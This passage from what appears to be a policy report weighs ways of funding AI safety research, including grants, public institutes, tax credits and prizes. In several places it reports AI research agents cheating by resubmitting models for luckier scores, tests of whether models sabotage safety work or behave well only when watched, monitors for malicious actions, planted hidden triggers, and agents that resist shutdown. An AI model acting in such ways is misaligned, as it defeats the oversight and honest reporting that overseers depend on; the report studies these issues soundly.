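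Subsidising only one developer is also risky. A modest subsidy can intensify the race and make a disaster more likely, even if the developer is somewhat more careful than its rivals. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely in the model, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But the government would have to choose the winner, and the result assumes that the winner gains nothing from arriving sooner or reaching higher performance. In his own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen judges that subsidies with conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better than changing prices alone, though the model does not test such conditions.

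### Researchers or compute

Extra money adds little research if the thing in short supply is hard to buy. If few people can do alignment research, a new grant may mostly raise their salaries or move them from one laboratory to another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. But if trained researchers are waiting for chips, paying for compute could produce more research quickly.

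Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, and assigned five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. It then saw the method's score on several safety benchmarks and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

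The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20 percent. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

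Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have benefited from lucky scores. Still, the agents were much cheaper to run, at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 leaves out the chips for training and testing, and the work of the people who built and checked the benchmarks.

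Compute can replace some scarce human labour on failures that researchers can already measure. But several of these failures, such as hallucination and jailbreaks, matter to paying customers. Companies already have reason to work on them and can run the same agents themselves, so public money may add little to what they would do anyway.

Other alignment research is harder to hand over to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices, leaving people wrongly confident that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives several reasons to expect this. Training may leave mostly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones. Agents may rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate, and systems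 with the same training may make the same mistakes.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. As agents take over more of the experiments, the main shortage may be of people who can find new failures, design good tests and check the results.

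Compute could also become scarce again. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them, and safety progress could fall behind capabilities. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this would mean a lower α, which makes cheap compute for everyone more likely to increase the danger.

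## Government grants and public research institutes

Governments can pay for safety research in four ways. They can award competitive grants, choosing among projects that researchers propose. They can employ researchers directly in public laboratories. They can subsidise compute by giving researchers free or discounted computing time, or credits for using a company's models. Or they can offer tax credits, which let a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill.

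Additionality depends a good deal on who chooses the research. Officials who award grants or run a laboratory can choose work that no company would pay for. Under a tax credit, the company chooses, and it has a strong incentive to start with projects it already wanted to do. With subsidised compute, the funder decides who gets it, and the researchers usually decide how to use it.

### What grants achieved in energy and medicine

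Funders try to pick the strongest applicants, so simply comparing companies that won grants with companies that didn't would exaggerate what the grants achieved. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award. She used the department's records of grants to small energy companies from 1995 to 2013, which covered more than 4,500 applicants. In each competition, officials ranked the applicants before they knew how many would win. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. If two companies win, the second and third are probably about equally good, so the third company's results show roughly what would have happened to the second without the money.

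The first grant a company could win was worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of early work. It raised the company's later patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250 percent. It also raised employment by 19 percent, payroll by 29 percent and revenue by 15 percent. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft of the research, found that a grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. If the grants had only replaced money companies would have found elsewhere, the winners and near-winners should have ended up about the same.

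Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. It doubled citation-weighted patents, a much smaller effect per dollar than the first grant's, and had no detectable effect on staff, payroll or revenue. The patent result may overstate the grant's effect, because these competitions had too few applicants for Howell to compare companies near the cutoff. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, she attributes part of the problem to the rules, which barred applicants from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners did not apply again, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital.

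The first grant helped most when a company was young or had few patents. Each award a company had already won reduced the effect on patents by 20 percent. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found no crowding out from these early grants on average, but larger companies that won many awards did seem to use public money in place of private investment. Howell also thought it unlikely that grants help mainly by signalling a company's quality to investors. Santoleri and his co-authors tested that idea directly in a European scheme that gave some companies a quality stamp but no money, and those companies did no better afterwards.

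Public money can also go to scientists outside companies, and firms may then do less research themselves. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. Some research areas win more of the borderline cases than others by luck. Suppose ten applications in one area fall close to the funding cutoff, where chance would fund five. If seven succeed, the area has two extra grants because of luck rather than greater promise.

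Azoulay and colleagues compared these windfalls with the number of patents companies later took out. They counted all private patents in related fields, including those that did not build on NIH research, so any fall in companies' own work would have lowered the total. An extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant addressed.

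Publicly funded research seems to influence companies mostly through published papers. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, describes an analysis of 365,380 NIH grants. Only 8.4 percent of them led directly to a patent, but about 31 percent produced research that private patents cited. These figures don't show what companies would have done without the research.

### Why safety research is a different case

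Howell's strongest results come from companies that had little money and few other ways to get it. Frontier developers are more like the large repeat winners, for whom grants seem to displace private money. A university group or small non-profit is more like the companies that were short of money, but it doesn't usually seek venture capital or customers, so her percentages don't predict how much safety research a grant would add.

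Patents are also a poor measure of whether safety grants succeed. Companies patent inventions they hope to profit from, but the case for public money is strongest for safety research that no company could profit from. Such research might produce no patents and still be worth far more than it cost. A rise in private AI patents might even be a bad sign if companies had used public safety findings to build more capable systems. Unlike a grant for one disease that also helps with another, a safety grant that helps a developer build a more powerful model may put the public in more danger.

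The NIH also funds an established profession with many trained scientists, whereas AI safety research has far fewer specialists. Azoulay and colleagues followed patents over three decades, and safety research may have far less time.

The studies suggest funding people who have few other sources of money. They also offer some evidence on how tightly to specify the work. After 2018 the US Air Force let small companies propose anything they thought it would need, alongside its usual competitions on narrow topics such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Howell reports for NBER that winning an open award made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, attract venture capital and obtain patents, while winning a narrow award had no measurable effect on these outcomes. This fits the argument for push funding of exploratory work, although the Air Force was an eager customer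 and most safety research has no such customer.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025. The fund had about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The original backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Canadian AI safety institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

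The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an AISI researcher for about four weeks to improve the proposal before the final assessment.

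In February 2026 AISI announced 60 winners in eight countries. The fund had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, the Australian government and several charitable funds had also joined. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million over 60 projects is about £450,000 each. Some recipients could also get computing time from AWS and advice from AISI's alignment team.

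Three of the projects show how much additionality can vary within one fund. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape behaviour. With colleagues, they are applying this work to the control of AI systems, for example by asking what a system should remember and forget. No developer had an obvious reason to hire them for this, and without the grant they might well have worked on something else.

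LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the checker has as little ability as possible to pursue goals of its own. LawZero had made this its central project before the grant, so the grant may have expanded or sped up the work more than it created it.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a way of training models that makes the result easier to predict, and perhaps to steer towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the fund will have paid for advances in capabilities as well as safety research.

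Published results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper, credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Alignment midtraining adds material about good behaviour to a model's training after the model has learned general language skills but before its final tuning. The paper cites work on the subject that OpenAI published in March and Anthropic in May, so companies were already interested in the technique and the grants did not open a neglected field. But they paid for outsiders to look for weaknesses in a method that developers might come to rely on, which is useful even when developers run their own tests. The two funders share the credit for this work.

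It is too early to say how much research the Alignment Project has added overall. Researchers applied for more money than the fund had, but some of the winners could have found another donor. AISI could learn more by following the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded. The more of them who did their projects anyway, the less research the grants probably added. AISI could use reviewers' scores to focus on the applicants closest to the funding cutoff, as Howell did. With so few applicants, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

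### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's gift made up about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of its growth between launch and February. At the average grant size, it would pay for 12 projects. OpenAI gives the sum as $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and states that it had no influence over project selection and that its money simply allowed more already approved projects to go ahead. If so, the gift fits the definition of additionality well, provided those projects had no other backer and OpenAI did not cut its own research to pay for it.

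The fund's rules give donors a larger role than that statement suggests. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a final assessment by a panel that excludes the AISI researchers who helped the applicants. But each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and these reviews inform the final decision. The guidance dates from the launch, before OpenAI joined, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account. But it gives applicants whose research might embarrass a donor some reason to worry.

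Some donors also have their own priorities. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a Canadian research organisation put $1 million into four Canadian projects, each of which will receive up to $165,000 a year. That is a reasonable use of Canadian money, but it shows that a shared fund does not always pool its money and give it to the best proposals.

The advisory board also has connections to the field. Its members include Bengio, whose non-profit received a grant; Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research; and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In a field this small, a board without such ties would probably have little expertise. The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is for members to stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations and for the fund to publish who took part in each decision.

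Company contributions let the government fund more projects and let developers share the cost of research that all of them can use. A voluntary arrangement is fragile, though, because a company that dislikes the results can decline to give again. A compulsory levy on the industry would remove that option.

### Programmes for provable safety

The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. The programme has funded work that companies largely neglect. The foundation asked for methods that could establish with high confidence that a system would stay within stated safety limits. It planned to spend $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, the funder that later became Coefficient Giving. The first awards, in late 2023, came to $10.9 million.

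The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky long-term projects, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to build a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system will work, such as an electricity grid, and to let the system act only when software can check a proof that the action is acceptably safe.

A public programme is unlikely to crowd out company research here, because Delaney and colleagues found almost no company papers on systems that are safe from the outset. But the companies may have had good reasons to avoid this research. A proof is only as reliable as the mathematical model behind it, and nobody has a precise model of everything a general-purpose chatbot might affect. Even if the method works for an electricity grid, frontier developers may have no use for it in their main products.

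### Public laboratories and access to models

A public laboratory can build up expertise that a series of short grants cannot. The AI Security Institute (AISI) states on the website for *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from companies does not necessarily increase the number of safety researchers, because the total stays the same if a company does not replace a safety researcher who leaves for a public institute. In that case, the public gains her independence and work that she was not free to do or publish before.

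Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether advanced models would sabotage safety research when placed in the role of research assistant at a frontier developer. They also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model might behave well only because it knew it was being watched. When asked to separate records of AISI's own coding work from records of simulated tasks, the models did little better than chance. That makes the tests more believable, but Souly and colleagues warn that a model might still wait to sabotage research until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Although a developer could run the same tests on its own models, it would lack AISI's independence because it has a commercial interest in the results.

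Such work requires access to the newest models, which a government cannot always buy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had blocked testing organisations outside the United States from using frontier models. AISI has since resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with leading developers and the US government. A larger budget would not have solved the problem, because foreign companies and a foreign government controlled access.

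Researchers without access to frontier models can still do useful work. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs these models and a great deal of compute, but have no special advantage in many other areas, including theory. The company has an interest in this division of labour, since it leaves outsiders with less to inspect. Even so, the division fits the Alignment Project's grants in economics and mathematics, and it suggests that a public funder without access should favour such subjects over tests of the latest systems.

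Funding also limits what public institutes can do. The UK government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A small institute can test models and write guidance, but it can't run experiments on anything like the scale of a frontier developer.

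### Safety research in the UK plan of October 2026

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI spending package that included a further £120 million for AISI. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, puts the total for "AI security initiatives" at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Most of that is not for safety research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the components, which add up to £415 million.

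| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research into their risks, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and businesses |
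| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks |

Only the money for AISI, 29 percent of the total, is mainly for making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The other items use AI to protect the country from dangers that may or may not come from AI. For example, a laboratory that detects a new virus sooner is useful whether the virus came from a market, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using a chatbot. The Singapore Consensus counts preparing society for failures and misuse as a branch of safety research, so some of this money would qualify under its broader definition, though it would not make models more honest or easier to control.

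The £120 million also pays for AISI to test new models for the government and help write standards, so only part of it goes to research. If AISI spent the whole sum on grants, it could pay for more than four funds the size of the Alignment Project. HM Treasury lists the sum without saying how many years it covers, so the annual budget cannot be calculated from it.

Two other items may or may not count as funding for AI safety research. HM Treasury lists an extra £60 million for buying new technology from British companies, shared between health care and "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", but doesn't say how much goes to each. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. Its findings may help researchers, but its main job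 is to deal with emergencies.

### Slow payments and changes of plan

A grant can take so long to arrive that the research is out of date before it starts. The Alignment Project planned to notify applicants by 19 November 2025, less than four months after launch, but announced the winners about three months after that date. This is not especially slow for a public grant, but developers may release new models in the meantime. Delay matters less for a theory that applies to any model than for a test of a particular one.

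AISI also runs the Challenge Fund, a smaller programme for security and safety research that opened in March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put its total at £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page gives two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks for improving the proposal and up to four more for a decision. The official listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allows up to 12 weeks for the shortlist and another 12 for the decision, so applicants could wait several months longer than the *Grants* page suggests.

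The Challenge Fund is unusual in requiring additionality. It asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can easily make this claim, which is hard for reviewers to check, so the condition works better as a guide to what AISI wants than as a safeguard. Reviewers could make it more useful by asking whether an applicant has other funders and what she would do if rejected.

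The Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund both normally pay after the work is done. The Alignment Project pays monthly, while the Challenge Fund's official listing mentions payment at the end of the whole project. Paying in arrears protects taxpayers from researchers who deliver nothing. But a large university can wait for the money, while a new non-profit may not be able to cover its salaries. Howell's results suggest that grants help most when applicants are short of money, and late payment is most likely to exclude those applicants. The Alignment Project allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

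Plans can also change after researchers have begun to rely on them. In February 2026 AISI promised that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August AISI said on the project's website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, so this is not evidence of a budget cut, and the extra £120 million came two months later. The change still created uncertainty for any researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal and any student deciding whether to enter the field.

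When public funding falls, private money may not fund the same kind of research. In a study of 22 American universities, Howell and her co-authors found that researchers whose federal funding fell sharply published less, especially basic research. They became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent but only about half as likely to start a high-technology company. This was partly because they shifted towards company funders, who more often kept control of the results. If the same happened in AI safety, a cut in grants would reduce the open, exploratory work that companies have least reason to fund, even if total spending on university research did not fall.

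Small budgets also limit which problems researchers can take on. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research by importance and by whether $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. All but one named at least one area that scored well on both. But eight areas were rated important but too hard for that budget, including understanding how models reason internally and preventing theft of the files that contain a trained model. The Alignment Project's largest grants were worth about $1.3 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, well below the $10 million in the survey. The survey results are only a rough guide, because some areas had just three or four ratings and many respondents were judging the prospects of their own field.

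### Subsidised compute and tax credits

O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models. They point to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers computing time and other tools. Restricting such help to universities and non-profits avoids much of the crowding out that would occur if frontier developers could claim it, because a university group without chips might not otherwise run its experiments.

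The kind of model access researchers get matters as much as the amount. Credits let them query a company's model and study its answers, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. Interpretability research usually requires the model's weights and activations, which companies rarely share for their best systems. Researchers can use open models instead, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiment with automated researchers, but the findings may not hold for the most advanced closed models.

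Model credits from AI developers also make public research dependent on those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the government's £100 million. At list prices this is a generous gift, but providing the credits may cost the companies much less. If they withdrew the credits, the laboratory would have to find other funding or change its research.

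A tax credit does not require officials to choose projects. The hypothetical project discussed earlier, which costs $50 million and earns the company $40 million, would become profitable with a credit worth slightly more than 20 percent of its cost. But if the company already spends $500 million a year on qualifying research, the government would pay about $110 million in credits to obtain one additional $50 million project. Limiting the credit to spending above last year's level would reduce the government's bill to about $10 million, but it would also give the company an incentive to relabel other work as safety research so that its safety spending appeared to grow.

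Tax credits for start-up investors show how a subsidy can fail when people relabel what they would have done anyway. Most US states offer these credits to individuals who invest in young companies. Howell and her co-authors found that the credits increased the number of these investments by about 18 percent but did not lead to more high-technology companies or jobs. Many investors were company insiders or relatives of the founder who would have invested anyway, and the credit only gave them a reason to call themselves "angel" investors. Professional investors hoping for a very large return largely ignored it.

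A credit for safety research would face the same problem, with an even vaguer boundary. Tax officials would have to decide whether training a model to follow instructions more reliably was safety research or product development, and the companies claiming the credit would have better lawyers than the government. Many countries already give a general tax credit for research, which avoids this dispute because it also covers capability research. A general credit could make AI safer or more dangerous, like the cheap compute in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Tax credits also do little for universities and charities, which generally pay no tax on their research, or for companies that are losing money, unless the government pays the credit in cash.

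## Prizes for safety results

Grants, public laboratories and tax credits pay for research whether or not it succeeds. A prize is a sum that a funder promises in advance to whoever achieves a stated result. It differs from a bug bounty, in which a company pays for each flaw that outsiders find in a product it already has. It also differs from an award for past work, which could not have prompted that work because the funder had promised nothing, though it may lead other researchers to hope for one. Open Philanthropy made an award of this kind in 2023, when it gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on risks to human survival.

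### When a prize should beat a grant

*AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026) argues that a prize is most useful when nobody can predict who will solve a problem and judges can easily check a solution. Prizes also work better when winning brings fame, because people then work harder than the money alone would justify. Entrants must be able to pay for their research until the prize is awarded.

Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem at a cost of $1 million. One team has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and the other nine have a 5 percent chance each. Every team knows its own chances, but the funder can't tell the teams apart. If the funder gives grants to five teams at random, it spends $5 million for a 41 percent chance of a solution. If it offers a $3 million prize instead, the strong team enters, because a 50 percent chance of $3 million is worth $1.5 million. The weak teams stay out,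 because their chance is worth only $150,000. The funder now has a 50 percent chance of a solution and pays $1.5 million on average.

The prize works better here because the teams know how strong they are and the funder does not. If the funder could tell which team was strongest, a $1 million grant to that team would buy the same chance of success for less.

The strong team also has to find $1 million before it has won anything. If it can't, it will stay out, and the funder will get nothing. Delaney suggests combining a prize with some upfront funding. Amazon did this in a contest on the safety of AI coding assistants, selecting and paying ten university teams to compete.

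Delaney also sees an advantage in paying late, because a philanthropist whose investments are growing fast might more than double the money before handing it over. A reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If both could double their money in a year, £2 million next year would be worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today. Researchers who had to borrow to cover their salaries might value the delayed prize even less.

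A larger prize is not always better. In the example, a $50 million prize would attract all ten teams. Together they would spend $10 million to raise the chance of a solution from 50 to 68 percent, and each would have a reason to hide its findings from the other nine. Delaney lists this duplication and secrecy among the main drawbacks of prizes. He proposes smaller prizes along the way for partial results and failed attempts that look promising, provided the winners share them.

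A rule that winners must publish can lead the best entrant to forgo the prize. ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve reasoning puzzles, requires winners to release their code. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but chose not to release its code, so the $25,000 first prize went to a team that scored two percentage points lower. MindsAI released its work the next year, when it came third. ARC Prize still had not paid its grand prize after the 2025 round.

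### Which safety problems have a checkable answer

Delaney's favourite candidate is compute verification, meaning ways to check what AI chips are used for. Governments might need this to trust one another to keep an agreement. The AI Futures Project has argued for fitting data centres with equipment that lets them run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could set a maximum cost for such a device and offer a prize for a working prototype, or make an advance market commitment by promising to buy a certain number.

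Judges could measure a prototype's cost and speed within days. Testing its security would take longer, because a device that withstands every attack the judges try may still fail against one they did not think of. The rules could set a period in which hired engineers try to train a model despite the device. Chip companies could afford to compete, but most academic groups would need a grant to build hardware.

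Delaney places AI control between hardware and alignment. AI control is research on using a model safely even if it may be working against its users. He imagines a prize for a monitor, built on a weak model, that catches a stated share of a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed compute budget. A monitor that flagged every action would meet these rules, so they would also need to limit false alarms. The R-Judge test has much the same fault, since a model can beat real competitors on it by always answering "unsafe".

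For some interpretability problems, the prize organizer already knows the answer. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a hidden trigger into an open model and offered $50,000 in prizes for identifying it. Because they had chosen the trigger, they could check an answer immediately. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a similar method on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. The agency planted flaws in real software and scored automated systems on finding and repairing them.

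A developer that suspects its own model of hidden behaviour has no such key. A method that finds a planted trigger may miss behaviour that arose by accident in training. Delaney also worries that interpretability changes too fast for prizes, since a technique that looks central today may be out of favour in a year. This is a good reason for a funder to specify the result it wants and leave the method open, as the hidden-trigger contest did.

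He doubts that anyone can describe a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. A model that behaved well only while people were watching could pass a behavioural test. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but judges would still have to decide whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. A funder can instead ask a panel of experts to decide, but this takes up the time of scarce specialists, and entrants may write what they think the panel wants to read.

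### Four contests and what they paid for

Four contests since 2022 have offered prizes for different kinds of safety research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit unconnected with ARC Prize, sought methods for "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means training a model to answer honestly about things it knows, even when people cannot check. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sets out the rules. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was for tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for ideas on two theoretical problems, how to prevent an AI system from learning the wrong goal and how to design one that lets people shut it down. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks for measuring and reducing AI risks, and announced the results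 in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

| Contest | Largest prize offered | Entries | Largest prize paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK (2022) | $50,000 | 197 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | $100,000 | 99 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | $100,000 | 118 | $16,000 | About $66,000 |
| SafeBench (2024–25) | $50,000 | Nearly 100 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

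The four prizes paid about $645,000 in total, slightly more than the Alignment Project's average grant, so they are evidence about small prizes. In three of the four, nobody came close to the largest sum on offer.

ARC explained its problem with the example of a camera guarding a diamond. If a thief makes the camera show a false picture, a model might contain the information that the diamond is gone but still report what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC had published a list of cases in which known training methods failed. It promised $5,000 for any method that worked in every listed case, even if ARC could find a new case in which it failed.

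ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and many entrants had the same ideas. ARC had tried to limit this duplication by reserving the right to publish an idea during the contest along with a case in which it failed, which later entrants would have to overcome. ARC also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls, with slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The contest was disappointing as a source of new solutions, but ARC had also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it awarded at least $1,000 for each of 56 proposals.

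Researchers still shared some ideas during the contest. In a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one winner estimated that an earlier comment by another researcher, Scott Viteri, had doubled his chance of having his idea. He therefore treated half of the credit as joint, split that half equally, and proposed that Viteri receive a quarter of his prize.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had a more measurable target, which entrants could have gamed. For example, someone could swap the answers to a set of true-or-false questions so that better models scored worse. McKenzie and colleagues therefore had people check a sample of the answers in every winning task. Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have tailored their tasks to.

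One winning task asked models to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the proverb too well to follow the instruction. Performance fell with model size on all 11 winning tasks, but none earned more than a third prize. The contest could measure the decline, but its importance was a matter of opinion, and McKenzie and colleagues did not think any entry had shown convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

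The decline did not always last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task levelled off or recovered. McKenzie and colleagues count seven recoveries, but add that on three of those tasks the larger models still did worse than small ones. For $55,000, the contest helped researchers discover that a trend in small models can reverse in larger ones, which is probably more valuable than any single task.

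The FTX Future Fund funded this contest, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt two weeks after entries closed. Delaney advises anyone setting up a prize to use a reputable organisation with little risk of bankruptcy. If the funder collapses, researchers could spend a year on a problem and receive nothing for it.

AI Alignment Awards gave its largest prize to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems suggesting that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent or to cause its own shutdown. He then proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Nate Soares, one of the judges, called the entry "a great start". Another winner, Maximilian Snyder, proved that two properties that seem desirable in such an agent lead to circular preferences. Other prizes rewarded entrants' understanding more than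 their results. John Wentworth, also a judge, wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal was not particularly promising, as its author recognised, but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem.

Judges in a small field often know the entrants. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he could not receive it because he sat on its board. AI Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to a four-person team that included one of its advisers, Ethan Perez, and divided the money among the other three.

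### Paying for work already under way

Perez's team had used language models to write 154 sets of tests for other models. He worked at Anthropic, and a study of that size is unlikely to have depended on a chance of winning $6,000. The top SafeBench winner, AgentDojo, may also not have depended on the prize. It tests how well AI agents withstand attacks. Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich developed it together, released it in 2024, and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before it won $50,000. CAIS had opened the contest in March 2024, so the prize may have influenced the work, but researchers have good reasons to publish a useful benchmark anyway.

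The best direct evidence on whether prizes produce research that would not otherwise have been done comes from an older contest, the AI Alignment Prize. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it for four rounds. *Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano) reports more than 40 entries to the first round and an increase in prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. The fourth round, in 2018, paid $20,000 but attracted only ten entries. *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev) announced the prize's closure.

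Readers of that announcement disagreed about what the money had achieved. One had lost interest because most of the winners seemed likely to have done their work anyway. Another suspected that beginners had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. A third looked through all 16 awards and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. One winner replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time while designing molecules and finishing his coursework. Without the prize, another entrant probably would have written an essay much later or not at all.

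These few comments came from people who chose to respond, but they suggest the prize led outsiders to do some extra work and paid insiders for work they had already planned. One reader proposed deducting from the prize any salary or grant the winner had already received for the same research, which would direct more of the money to people without other support. Another objected that a year was too short a trial, because researchers would plan around a prize only if they expected it to continue. One of the organisers thought the prize had offered too little money and prestige, and that prestige was harder to supply.

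In a brief 2022 review of alignment prizes, the research organisation Rethink Priorities also cites Zorina Khan's empirical work, which suggests that many historical prizes were less successful than people commonly believe. According to the same report, successful prizes have often been for engineering problems with a clear criterion for winning. Delaney gives the example of DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles, which brought people with many different skills into the field. Most entries to the alignment contests could not be judged by a test as clear as whether a vehicle completes a course.

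### A billion dollars for solving alignment

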